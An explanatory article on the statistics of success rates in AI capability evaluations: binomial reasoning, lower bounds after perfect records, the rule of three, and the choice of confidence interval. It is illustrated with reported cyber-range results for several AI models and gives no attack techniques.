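# Sample Sizes and Confidence Bounds for Success Rates in AI Capability Evaluations

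## What is a success rate, and how is it estimated from runs?

A success rate is the share of a model's attempts at a task that succeed. The task has a checkable outcome, such as repairing a fault in a program or taking control of a simulated company network, and the model works until it succeeds or hits a limit on time or computation. Each attempt, graded as a success or a failure, is called a run. In *When Success Rates Mislead*, Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of models, gives the example of 22 successes in 100 runs and says evaluators usually do a few dozen or a hundred runs. Long tasks often get far fewer. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, the model made 12 attempts when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, set it to break into a hardened simulated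 network called Zero Energy.

Developers and governments want to know how often the model would succeed if the runs continued. Ten or twelve runs are only a sample, and a second sample from the same model can give a different result. Long-established statistical methods for reasoning from such samples also apply to language models, but only under conditions that AI evaluations do not always meet.

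### Why the same model passes and fails the same task

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the software converts the scores into probabilities and usually draws the next token at random according to them. An agent is a model that issues commands and reads the results in a loop. If two runs of an agent on the same task draw different tokens, the agent can issue different commands, get different results, and proceed differently from then on.

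*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) separates this source of variation from several outside the model. A web page or database may have changed since the last run, a tool may time out, or the provider's servers may process the same request slightly differently. An evaluator who fixes the seed of the random number generator can often repeat the token draws exactly, but fixing the seed doesn't prevent these outside changes.

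Evaluators can also turn off the random draw by setting the "temperature" to zero, so that the software always takes the highest-scoring token. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains why runs still differ. Computers round the results of additions, so the order in which they add numbers affects the last digits, and that order depends partly on how many requests a server is handling together. When the two best tokens have nearly equal scores, a change in the last digit can swap their ranking.

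*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much results vary between identical runs on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems. The study combined three openly available models, two agent programs and two temperature settings, and ran each of the twelve combinations ten times on the whole set. Within a combination, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points in the share of problems solved, and setting the temperature to zero did not remove the spread. In one example, two runs of the model Qwen3-32B at temperature zero began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning about a fault in the web framework Django. At token 94, one run continued with "search" and the other with "check". In the first run, the model then looked inside a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while in the second it searched the whole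 directory, found the right place and passed.

Scores on a single task can vary between runs by much more than a few points. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office software and gives partial credit, one model scored 0.80 on an expense-reimbursement task in its first run and 0.10 in its third. This variation is hard to see in averages over many tasks. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) reports that two runs of one web agent can have nearly the same total but different results on a good fraction of the individual tasks.

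### Why long tasks get so few runs

The obvious remedy is to run the task many more times. This takes little compute for short tasks, but the amount grows with the length of the task. AISI's *More compute, more capability* shows that in hacking and software engineering, an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on one that takes an hour, and billions on one that takes a week. Evaluators cannot save much compute by stopping runs early, because they would miss successes that come late. About 8% of AISI's own hacking tasks yielded a success only after the institute raised the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

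Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours, 73.1 million tokens and $168, while the older GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 42.6 hours and $429 per success. At GPT-6.2 Astra's medians, twelve runs come to about 185 hours of model time and $2,000. A government institute can surely afford that, so money alone hardly explains why there were only twelve runs. Prices also vary widely between models. According to AISI figures reported in The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, a 100-million-token test on a simulated network costs about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

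Time is often the tighter limit. AISI's *Optimal stopping* notes that evaluations are growing longer while fast release cycles leave less time for them. Costs also multiply when an evaluator has to cover many models and tasks. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) estimates that running everything eight times would cost about $320,000.

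### The true rate and the observed rate

The true success rate, p, is the probability that a run under stated conditions succeeds. Evaluators cannot observe it directly, but their share of successes would approach it if they repeated the run indefinitely. The observed success rate is the number of successes divided by the number of runs, k/n. It estimates p and would average out to p over many repetitions of the whole experiment, but because the runs vary and there are few of them, any one observed rate may be well above or below p.

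The words "under stated conditions" matter because p depends on the model's tools, instructions and budget, and on the task, as well as on the model itself. No model that AISI tested completed "The Last Ones", another of its simulated networks, on a budget below 30 million tokens. A model's true success rate on that network can therefore be near zero with a small budget and substantial with a larger one, so a success rate reported without the budget is hard to interpret.

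Many published scores come from a single run of each task. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) criticises this practice as one trial of a random process. A single run gives an observed success rate of either 0% or 100% for that task, whatever the true rate is.

### Seven successes in ten runs

If a model succeeds in seven of ten runs at a task, its observed success rate is 70%. To find out which true success rates could have produced this result, we assume a value p for the true rate and compute the probability of the result given p.

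Take one particular order of events, seven successes followed by three failures. Its probability is p multiplied by itself seven times, times (1 − p) multiplied by itself three times. Every other order with seven successes has the same probability, and there are 120 such orders, so the total is 120 × p^7 × (1 − p)^3. In general, the probability of exactly k successes in n runs is

P(k) = C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k),

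where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n runs succeed. This is the binomial formula. For seven successes in ten runs it gives:

| True success rate | Probability of exactly 7 successes in 10 runs |
|---|---|
| 30% | 0.9% |
| 40% | 4.2% |
| 50% | 11.7% |
| 60% | 21.5% |
| 70% | 26.7% |
| 80% | 20.1% |
| 90% | 5.7% |
| 95% | 1.0% |

The natural single estimate is 70%, because that true rate makes seven successes in ten runs most probable. Rates of 60% and 80% make this result almost as probable. A model that succeeds only half the time would produce exactly seven successes in about one experiment out of nine, and seven or more in 17% of experiments. A true rate of 90% fits worse, but would still produce exactly seven successes in one experiment out of seventeen. The result casts strong doubt on true rates of 30% or 95%, but ten runs are too few to distinguish a true rate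 of 50% from one of 80%.

The formula rests on two assumptions. The runs must be independent, meaning that the outcome of one doesn't affect the outcome of another, because the formula multiplies their probabilities. The success rate must also be constant across runs, because the formula uses the same p in every factor.

An agent that stores lessons from earlier attempts and reads them in later ones breaks both assumptions. A provider that changes the model behind its service halfway through the series may also break them. Pooling runs of several tasks into one count raises a related problem, because tasks differ in difficulty. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) therefore separates the variation between repeated runs of one task from the differences between tasks. Ten runs of one task by an unchanged model, each from a clean start, come close to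 what the formula requires.

### The standard error

A table of probabilities is clumsy to report, so evaluators usually summarise the uncertainty in one number. The standard error is the standard deviation of the observed rate over imagined repetitions of the experiment, or roughly the typical distance between the observed rate and the true one. A single run, counted as 1 for success and 0 for failure, has variance p(1 − p). Under independence the variances of n runs add up to n × p(1 − p), and dividing the count by n divides the variance by n². Hence

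standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n ).

With p = 50% and ten runs, this is 15.8 percentage points. In about two-thirds of such experiments, the observed rate will fall within that distance of 50%, which means four, five or six successes.

The product p(1 − p) is largest at p = 50%, where it equals 0.25, and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. With ten runs, the standard error is 14.5 percentage points at a true success rate of 70%, 9.5 at 90% and 3.1 at 99%. Results vary most when success and failure are equally likely, and vary little when a model nearly always succeeds.

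The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many runs. At a true success rate of 50%, the standard error falls from 15.8 percentage points with 10 runs to 7.9 with 40 and 4.0 with 160. For a test like Zero Energy, going from 12 runs to 48 would raise the cost from about $2,000 to $8,000 and the model time from 185 hours to about 740, based on the median figures for GPT-6.2 Astra.

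Because p is unknown, evaluators substitute the observed rate, as *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) describes. For seven successes in ten runs, this gives a standard error of 14.5 percentage points. The substitution works tolerably in the middle of the scale but fails at the ends. If every run succeeds, the formula gives a standard error of zero, however few the runs.

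### Confidence, bounds and coverage

A confidence interval uses the reasoning behind the table to give a range of true rates. There are several standard ways to calculate one, and some suit small samples better than others. One method excludes every true rate that would make the observed result too unlikely. For seven successes in ten runs, it excludes rates below 35%, where seven or more successes would occur less than about 2.5% of the time, and rates above 93%, where seven or fewer would occur less than about 2.5% of the time. The two 2.5% limits add up to 5%, so the remaining range of 35% to 93% is a 95% confidence interval. With only ten runs, it covers more than half of the scale from 0% to 100%.

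Evaluators often need a bound in only one direction. To show that a model is reliable enough for a job, they need a lower bound on its success rate. A one-sided 95% lower confidence bound assigns the whole 5% error probability to the lower limit. If a model succeeds in seven of ten runs, this bound is about 39%, because a model with that true rate would have a 5% probability of seven or more successes. An upper bound works the same way in the other direction and is useful when the concern is that a model may be more capable than it appeared in the runs.

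The 95% figure means that if evaluators repeated the experiment many times and computed an interval each time, at least 95% of those intervals should contain the true rate. The percentage that do is the method's coverage. For example, if the true rate is 70% and each experiment has ten runs, the method above gives an interval that contains 70% when the model succeeds at least four times, and one that misses it otherwise. The model succeeds three times or fewer in about 1% of experiments, so the method's coverage at that rate is about 99%.

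A real model's true success rate is unknown, so nobody can check whether an interval contains it. Bowyer and colleagues instead chose the true rates themselves, generated 80,000 artificial datasets of 3 to 100 results each, and counted how often each method's interval contained the chosen rate.

The 95% describes how often the method produces an interval that contains the true rate, not the probability that this model's true rate lies between 35% and 93%. Bowyer and colleagues call the second reading a common misinterpretation, and an invented population of models illustrates the difference. Suppose 950 models have a true rate of 30% on some task, another 50 have a true rate of 70%, and each model makes ten runs. About 989 of the 1,000 resulting intervals contain the model's true rate, which is more than the 95% the method guarantees.

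About 9 of the weaker models (950 × 0.9%) and about 13 of the stronger ones (50 × 26.7%) succeed exactly seven times. All 22 have the same interval, 35% to 93%, but it contains the true rate only for the 13 stronger models. The method's intervals contain the true rate for at least 95% of all the models, but for a model with seven successes the probability is only about 60%.

The difference arises because a confidence interval ignores how common weak and strong models were to begin with. To attach a probability to one model's success rate, an evaluator has to state a prior, a belief about which rates were plausible before any runs, and combine it with the run results. The resulting range is called a credible interval. Given the prior, a 95% credible interval contains the true rate with 95% probability, and a different prior gives a different interval.

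## What does it show when a model succeeds in every run?

On 1 December 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from Zero Energy, a test in which models attack a simulated network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, solved the test in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) both give the count for GPT-6.2 Astra as 12 successes in 12 runs. A set of runs that all succeeded is called a perfect record.

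Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The model had to take administrative control of one part of the network without human help. AISI had left a weak route in earlier simulations, but it left none in this one. Engadget reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would get in. Some of the conditions favoured the attacker. AISI tested the model without its usual safeguards against hacking, no security team watched the network, and a setup error gave the model more initial access than intended.

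A model that succeeds in all twelve runs has an observed success rate of 100%, but the runs show only, with 95% confidence, that its true success rate under these conditions is at least about 78%. That is not enough to conclude that the model always or nearly always succeeds. The calculation rests on the same two assumptions as the binomial formula, that the runs are independent and the success rate is constant.

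### The probability of a perfect record

If every run succeeds, there is only one possible order of events, so the binomial formula reduces to

P(perfect record) = p^n.

A model with a true success rate of 90% has an 81% chance (0.9 × 0.9) of succeeding in two runs out of two, and a 28% chance (0.9^12) of succeeding in twelve out of twelve. The table gives the probability of a perfect record for several true rates and numbers of runs.

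| Runs | p = 50% | p = 80% | p = 90% | p = 95% | p = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.1% | 33% | 59% | 77% | 95% |
| 10 | 0.10% | 11% | 35% | 60% | 90% |
| 12 | 0.02% | 7% | 28% | 54% | 89% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 1.2% | 12% | 36% | 82% |

A model that succeeds half the time would produce 12 successes in 12 runs about once in 4,100 experiments, so the Zero Energy result is very strong evidence against a true rate of 50%. It is much weaker evidence against a true rate of 90%. If an evaluator gave 12 runs each to 1,000 models with that rate, about 280 would succeed in every run.

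A likelihood ratio compares two candidate success rates by dividing the probability of the observed result under one rate by its probability under the other. The probability of 12 successes in 12 runs is about 3,600 times as high at a true rate of 99% as at 50%, and about 13 times as high as at 80%. The ratio is only 3.1 when 99% is compared with 90%, and 1.6 when it is compared with 95%. A ratio of 1.6 is very weak evidence, so anyone who thought 95% and 99% were equally plausible before the test should still be close to undecided after it.

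Each success multiplies the likelihood ratio between two candidate success rates by the quotient of those rates. For 99% against 50% that factor is 1.98, so the ratio almost doubles with every success and passes 20 at the fifth. For 99% against 95% the factor is only 1.04, and it takes 73 successes in a row to reach the same ratio. A model with a 95% success rate fails five times as often as one with a 99% rate, which is a large difference in practice, but both succeed in nearly all of their runs. Only their failures distinguish them, and 12 runs will often include none.

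Perfect records also turn up by chance when evaluators test many models. If ten models each have a true success rate of 80% and each makes 12 runs, the probability that at least one gets a perfect record is about 51%. A reader who hears only about that model would overestimate its success rate. This is less of a worry for Zero Energy, because AISI reported on only three models and disclosed the failures of the third.

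### Deriving the lower bound

The table covers only five true rates. To get a bound, we need the lowest rate that the result leaves standing.

A one-sided 95% lower confidence bound excludes every true rate that would give a result at least as good as the observed one less than 5% of the time. No result is better than a perfect record, so the probability in question is simply p^n. It rises with p, which means that all the excluded rates lie below a single boundary, where

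p^n = 0.05.

Taking the n-th root of both sides gives

lower bound = 0.05^(1/n).

For 12 runs, the bound is the twelfth root of 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996, a twelfth of that is −0.250, and e^(−0.250) is 0.779, or about 78%. As a check, a model with a true success rate of 77.9% would succeed in all 12 runs 5% of the time.

The same formula gives a lower bound of 5% for one success in one run, 55% for five in five, 74% for ten in ten, 86% for twenty in twenty and 97% for a hundred in a hundred. The gains shrink quickly as runs are added. Going from five runs to ten raises the bound by 19 percentage points, but going from ten to twenty raises it by only 12.

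Like any confidence bound, this one can be wrong. A model with a true success rate of 75% would succeed in all 12 runs in 3.2% of experiments, and each time the reported bound of 78% would be too high.

The evaluator chooses how much error to allow, and with only 12 runs this choice noticeably changes the lower bound. Solving p^12 = 0.10 gives a bound of 83% at 90% confidence, while solving p^12 = 0.01 gives 68% at 99% confidence. The same 12 runs can therefore support the claim that a model succeeds "at least 83% of the time" or "at least 68% of the time", and neither claim means much without its confidence level.

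The bound is also sensitive to a single failure. If GPT-6.2 Astra had failed one of its twelve runs, the one-sided 95% bound would have been 66% instead of 78%. The 78% figure therefore depends on the evaluators having graded all twelve runs correctly.

### Why no upper bound below 100% follows

To set an upper bound that excludes a high true rate, such as 99%, an evaluator has to show that a model with that rate would rarely do as badly as the tested model. After a perfect record this is impossible, whether the test had 12 runs or 12,000, because no model could have done better. The probability of a perfect record, p^n, rises with the true rate p and equals 1 at p = 100%, so the result fits a true rate of 100% better than any other.

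A model that succeeds in every run may still have a true success rate below 100%. A model that fails on average once in 200 runs would succeed in 12 out of 12 runs 94% of the time, and one that fails once in 1,000 would do so 99% of the time. Further successes raise the lower bound towards 100%, but it never reaches 100%, because for any number of runs there is some failure rate small enough that it would probably have produced no failures. A single failure under the stated conditions, however, shows that the true rate under those conditions is below 100%.

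A perfect record can therefore support a lower bound on a model's success rate, but it cannot support an upper bound below 100%. An evaluator who wants to show that a model is not reliable enough for a job needs to see it fail.

### How many runs without a failure are needed

Evaluators can also start from the reliability threshold that they care about and ask how long a perfect record has to be. The boundary condition is the same, but now p is given and n is unknown. Taking logarithms of p^n = 0.05 gives n × ln(p) = ln(0.05), and therefore

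n = ln(0.05) / ln(p),

rounded up to the next whole number. For a threshold of 80%, this is −2.996 / −0.223 = 13.4, so the evaluator needs 14 runs. With 13 runs, a model whose true rate is exactly 80% would still have a 5.5% chance of a perfect record, which is slightly too much. With 14 runs its chance is 4.4%.

The last column of the next table is the number of runs times $168, the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy.

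| Threshold | Runs needed without a failure | Chance that a model exactly at the threshold passes | Cost at $168 a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 3.1% | $840 |
| 80% | 14 | 4.4% | $2,350 |
| 90% | 29 | 4.7% | $4,870 |
| 95% | 59 | 4.8% | $9,910 |
| 99% | 299 | 5.0% | $50,200 |

Twelve successes in 12 runs are more than enough to place GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate above 50%, but placing it above 80% would have taken 14. To place it above 90%, AISI would have needed another 17 successes in a row after the first 12. Halving the failure rate that an evaluator wants to exclude roughly doubles the number of runs needed, as the step from 90% to 95% shows, and cutting it to a tenth multiplies that number by about ten.

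Testing under such a plan can stop at the first failure, because the model can no longer pass. Weak models therefore usually need few runs. If a model has a true success rate of 80%, the 29-run test stops after about five runs on average.

An evaluator whose model has succeeded in all of its first 12 runs may extend the series to 29 and use the result. This doesn't raise the error rate, because a model with a true success rate of 90% still has to succeed in all 29 runs, including the first 12, and the probability of that is 4.7% regardless of when the evaluator decided to continue. Discarding a series after a failure and starting again does raise the error rate. If the model gets a second attempt at 29 runs, the chance that a 90% model passes at least once rises to about 9%, and with enough attempts any model that can succeed at all will eventually pass.

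Plans that require success in every run also often reject good models. A model with a true success rate of 95% is above the 90% threshold, but it completes 29 runs without a failure only 23% of the time. Evaluators who can do more runs therefore often prefer plans that allow a few failures.

### The rule of three

The rule of three approximates the lower bound without logarithms. After n runs without a failure, the true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so the true success rate is above about 1 − 3/n.

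Medical researchers know the rule of three because they often face the same problem in small clinical trials. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained it to doctors in a 1983 JAMA article, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* If 300 patients take a new drug and none has a severe reaction, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate of severe reactions is about 3/300, or 1%. A hospital that gives the drug to 10,000 people could still see dozens of severe reactions. The same calculation applies to AI evaluations, with failed runs in place of severe reactions.

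The rule follows from the exact formula in two steps. Write q = 1 − p for the failure rate, so that the boundary condition becomes (1 − q)^n = 0.05, or

n × ln(1 − q) = −2.996.

For small q, ln(1 − q) is close to −q. Substituting −q and rounding 2.996 to 3 gives n × q = 3, so q = 3/n. The 3 comes from using 95% confidence. The same steps give 4.6/n for 99% confidence and 2.3/n for 90%.

Rounding 2.996 to 3 barely changes the bound. The other approximation is accurate only when q is small, and after five or ten runs, failure rates that are not small are still possible.

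| Runs without a failure | Exact lower bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 36.8% | 0% |
| 5 | 54.9% | 40.0% |
| 10 | 74.1% | 70.0% |
| 12 | 77.9% | 75.0% |
| 20 | 86.1% | 85.0% |
| 30 | 90.5% | 90.0% |
| 100 | 97.0% | 97.0% |

The rule is always cautious, because it overstates the failure rate that remains possible and so puts the lower bound on the success rate too low. It keeps only the first term of the expansion ln(1 − q) = −q − q²/2 − q³/3 − …, which makes the logarithm less negative than it is, so we need a larger q to reach −2.996. The error is roughly 4.5/n², or 3 percentage points at 12 runs and half a point at 30. With two runs, the rule gives a meaningless lower bound of −50%, while the exact bound is 22%.

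For five successes in five runs, the exact lower bound on the success rate is 55% and the rule of three gives 40%, so only the exact bound places the model above 50%. The exact bound can be computed on a pocket calculator, so there is little reason to use the rule for the sample sizes common in evaluations of long tasks. The rule is most useful for mental arithmetic with larger numbers. For example, excluding a failure rate of 1 in 100 takes about 300 runs without a failure, and excluding 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000.

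### One-sided and two-sided bounds

Statistical software often gives a lower limit that differs from the one-sided bound. For 12 successes in 12 runs, the one-sided 95% bound is 78%, but a program that uses the exact method will typically give a 95% confidence interval from about 74% to 100%.

Both figures are correct. The two-sided interval splits the 5% error probability equally between its two limits, so the lower limit comes from p^12 = 0.025 instead of p^12 = 0.05. This gives p = 0.025^(1/12) = 0.735, or about 74%. A rate of 76%, for example, would produce a perfect record in 3.7% of experiments, which is rare enough to exclude it at the 5% level but not at the 2.5% level.

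The evaluator has to choose between a one-sided bound and a two-sided interval before seeing the results. The two-sided interval reserves 2.5% for error in the upper limit. This is unnecessary after a perfect record, when the upper limit is 100% in any case, but the limit would have mattered if the model had succeeded in only four of the twelve runs. If an evaluator normally reports two-sided intervals but switches to the one-sided bound after a perfect record, the lower limits can be wrong up to 5% of the time and the upper limits up to 2.5% of the time, so the combined procedure no longer guarantees 95% coverage.

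Someone who only needs to know whether a model is reliable enough, or whether a dangerous capability has passed some level, can decide in advance to use the one-sided bound, which gives a higher lower limit from the same runs. Someone who wants to describe the model's performance without a particular threshold in mind should report the two-sided interval. After five successes in five runs, the one-sided bound is 55% and the two-sided lower limit is 48%, so an evaluator using the two-sided interval would need a sixth straight success to place the model above 50%. A report that gives only "95% confidence" doesn't tell the reader which method was used.

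### What "at least 78%" means

The bound of about 78% is the lowest success rate reasonably consistent with GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs on Zero Energy, not an estimate of its actual rate. A model with a true rate of 78% would get a perfect record in about one of every 20 such experiments, while a model that never fails would always get one. For a single rate from the middle of the range, 94% is a more natural choice, though still a convention, because at that rate a perfect record of 12 runs is as likely as not. To say which rates are probable, an evaluator would also need a prior belief about the model, and AISI's expectation that Zero Energy would remain unsolved through 2026 suggests how wrong such beliefs can be.

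The gap between the 78% bound and 100% reflects how few runs there were. It is not evidence that the model fails in some share of its runs, since no failures were observed. If the same model succeeded in 12 more runs, the bound would rise to 88%, even though the model had not changed.

For the same reason, lower bounds are a poor way to rank models that have different numbers of runs. Mathur reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it finished, while an unrelated infrastructure problem cut one run short. Its lower bound from the finished runs is 76%, against 78% for GPT-6.2 Astra. This difference is due entirely to the missing run and is no evidence that the newer model is more reliable. The newer model's lower cost and shorter run times are better evidence of progress. A model that failed some runs can even have a higher bound than one that failed none. With 95 successes in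 100 runs, the one-sided 95% bound is about 90%, well above the bound for a model that succeeded in all of its 12 runs. The model with 12 runs may well be better, but the evaluator has less evidence about it.

The 78% bound also applies only to the conditions of the test. The Jakarta Post quotes AISI as saying that its findings are "a floor, not a ceiling", and according to Help Net Security, AISI pointed out that better software around the model, a bigger budget or a human steering it could all improve the results. AISI's "floor" means that the true success rate might be higher under other conditions, whereas the 78% bound reflects our uncertainty about the true rate under the conditions AISI used.

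The setup error has the opposite effect. If it was present in all 12 runs, as AISI's account suggests, the calculation still holds, because the runs can still be independent and share one success rate. But the model effectively began as an attacker who already had a foothold in the network, so 78% is a lower bound on the success rate from that position. The success rate for an attack from outside, which AISI had meant to test, could be lower, and the 12 runs give no lower bound for it.

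Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British agency that helped design Zero Energy, warned against reading the results as proof that AI can "reliably compromise any hardened organization today", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. More runs of the same test would not remove this objection. A thousand successes in a thousand runs would put the true rate on Zero Energy above 99.7%, but they would still come from one small network with no defenders. Haigh did think it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks on their own. According to Help Net Security, he based this on the security practices that the NCSC commonly encounters, which cannot be learned from runs on Zero Energy.

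In the next version of the test, AISI plans to separate the two starting positions, outside and inside the network. Each will have its own true success rate, and the 12 existing runs won't count toward either because AISI also plans to strengthen the network's isolation. An evaluator who wants to show that a model's success rate is above 90% from both positions will need 29 new successes in a row from each.

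## Which confidence interval fits a small sample of successes and failures?

In April 2026, AISI tested Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network that an attacker needs 32 steps to take over. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, each with a budget of 100 million tokens. No model had finished it before, and AISI estimates that people would need about 20 hours. A later saved version of the model finished it in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* from May.

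The observed success rates are 30% and 60%. Different methods of calculating a 95% interval around such a rate give noticeably different results with ten runs. For 3 successes in 10 runs, four common methods put the lower limit between 2% and 11% and the upper limit between 58% and 65%. The differences are largest for models that almost always or almost never succeed, and the most familiar method is unreliable in those cases.

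### The Wald interval

The Wald interval takes the observed success rate, written p̂ = k/n, and adds and subtracts about two standard errors:

p̂ ± 1.96 × √( p̂(1 − p̂) / n ).

The method relies on the central limit theorem, which states that the average of many independent results approximately follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. A normally distributed quantity falls within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean 95% of the time. For 3 successes in 10 runs, the standard error is 14.5 percentage points, so the interval runs from 1.6% to 58.4%.

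The formula approximates the distribution of the observed rate as a bell curve and computes the standard error from the observed rate instead of the true one. With ten runs, both approximations are poor when the rate is near 0% or 100%. For 9 successes in 10 runs, the interval extends from 71% to an impossible 109%. For 10 in 10, the standard error is zero, so the interval is the single point 100%.

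D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, warn of the Wald interval's collapse to zero width after a perfect record in tests of agents that operate apps through the screen. A model with a true success rate of 90% gets a perfect record in 35% of ten-run experiments. The interval then excludes the true rate, so its coverage is only about 65%. At a true rate of 99%, nine in ten such experiments produce a perfect record, and coverage falls below 10%.

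Two common fixes don't help when all ten runs succeed. Some analysts replace 1.96 with a larger multiplier from the t-distribution, which is 2.26 for ten runs, but the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval still has zero width. Others use the bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the observed results and measures how much their averages vary. Every new sample also consists of ten successes, so the bootstrap interval has zero width too.

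### The Wilson interval

Edwin Wilson published a better approximation in 1927. His method also uses the normal distribution, but it computes a separate standard error for each candidate true rate p. The interval contains every p that satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n ).

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation for the two limits. With z = 1.96, its solutions are

( p̂ + z²/2n ± z × √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n ).

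For 3 successes in 10 runs, the 95% Wilson interval is 10.8% to 60.3%. Its midpoint is 35.6%, above the observed 30%, because the formula pulls the interval towards 50%, as if the evaluator had seen about two extra successes and two extra failures.

The same condition gives a sensible interval when every trial succeeds. With p̂ = 1 and n = 10, the squared condition is (1 − p)² ≤ 0.384 × p(1 − p). Dividing by 1 − p leaves 1 − p ≤ 0.384p, so p must be at least 1/1.384, and the interval runs from 72% to 100%.

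### The Clopper-Pearson interval

Clopper and Pearson's 1934 method uses the binomial formula directly instead of the normal distribution, so software often labels it "exact". It produced the interval given earlier of 35% to 93% for seven successes in ten runs. If k is the number of successes observed, the lower limit is the success rate at which k or more successes would have a 2.5% probability, and the upper limit is the rate at which k or fewer would.

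For 3 successes in 10 runs, the limits are 6.7% and 65.2%. If all n runs succeed, the lower limit is 0.025^(1/n), which is 69% for ten runs. This is the two-sided version of the bound derived for Zero Energy.

### Bayesian intervals with a beta prior

A Bayesian interval needs a prior, and the usual choice for a success rate is a beta distribution. Beta(a, b) is a curve over the rates from 0% to 100% whose height at p is proportional to

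p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1).

The probability of k successes in n runs is proportional to p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k). The evaluator updates the Beta(a, b) prior by multiplying it by this expression, which adds the exponents. The result, called the posterior, is another beta distribution, Beta(a + k, b + n − k). Each success raises the first parameter by one and each failure raises the second by one, so the prior acts like results from imaginary earlier runs.

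The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats all success rates as equally plausible. With this prior, 3 successes in 10 runs give a Beta(4, 8) posterior. Cutting 2.5% of the probability from each end leaves a 95% credible interval of 10.9% to 61.0%.

The table gives all four intervals for ten runs.

| Successes in 10 runs | Wald | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson | Bayesian, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
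| 3 | 1.6% to 58.4% | 10.8% to 60.3% | 6.7% to 65.2% | 10.9% to 61.0% |
| 6 | 29.6% to 90.4% | 31.3% to 83.2% | 26.2% to 87.8% | 30.8% to 83.3% |
| 9 | 71.4% to 108.6% | 59.6% to 98.2% | 55.5% to 99.7% | 58.7% to 97.7% |
| 10 | 100% to 100% | 72.2% to 100% | 69.2% to 100% | 71.5% to 99.8% |

The Wilson and Bayesian intervals are almost the same, although they come from different reasoning. The Clopper-Pearson interval is always wider than both. After ten successes in ten trials, the Bayesian upper limit is 99.8%, even though the results are no evidence against a rate of 100%, because the method cuts 2.5% of the probability from each end. Cutting the full 5% from the lower end gives an interval of 76% to 100%.

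### How the methods perform in simulations

Bowyer and colleagues compared the methods on their 80,000 artificial datasets. They drew 100 true success rates evenly from 0% to 100% and generated 200 datasets for each rate at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 results). With 100 results, the nominal 95% Wald intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, so they missed it one and a half times as often as they should. Coverage is worse for smaller samples, and the binomial formula gives an average of about 77% for Wald intervals with 10 results when the true rates are spread evenly in this way.

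Coverage of the Wilson and Bayesian intervals stayed close to 95% at all four sample sizes. This was guaranteed for the Bayesian interval, because credible intervals have exactly the right average coverage when the true rates come from the prior, and here they were drawn from the same uniform distribution that the prior assumed. Bowyer and colleagues therefore repeated the test with true rates clustered around 17%, 50% or 83%, while the analysis still assumed a uniform prior. In small samples, this mostly made the Bayesian intervals too wide, which is safer than too narrow, and the effect shrank as the samples grew.

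Their paper argues against a practice that Miller recommended in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024). Miller treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger imagined set. He computes the standard error of the average score, then adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors from that average, which for success-or-failure scores gives the Wald interval. He also suggests reporting the number of questions and printing the standard error in parentheses beneath each score. The motive, according to Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), is that one model may beat another because it got lucky in the choice of questions.

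Miller's approach works for partial credit as well as for success and failure, whereas the Wilson and Clopper-Pearson formulas need a count of successes. It also extends easily to comparisons of two models on the same questions. Its weaknesses hardly matter with thousands of questions. For example, a hypothetical model in Miller's paper scores 65.5% on the 5,000 questions of MATH, a mathematics benchmark. The Wald interval for that score is 64.2% to 66.8%, and the Wilson interval is the same to one decimal place.

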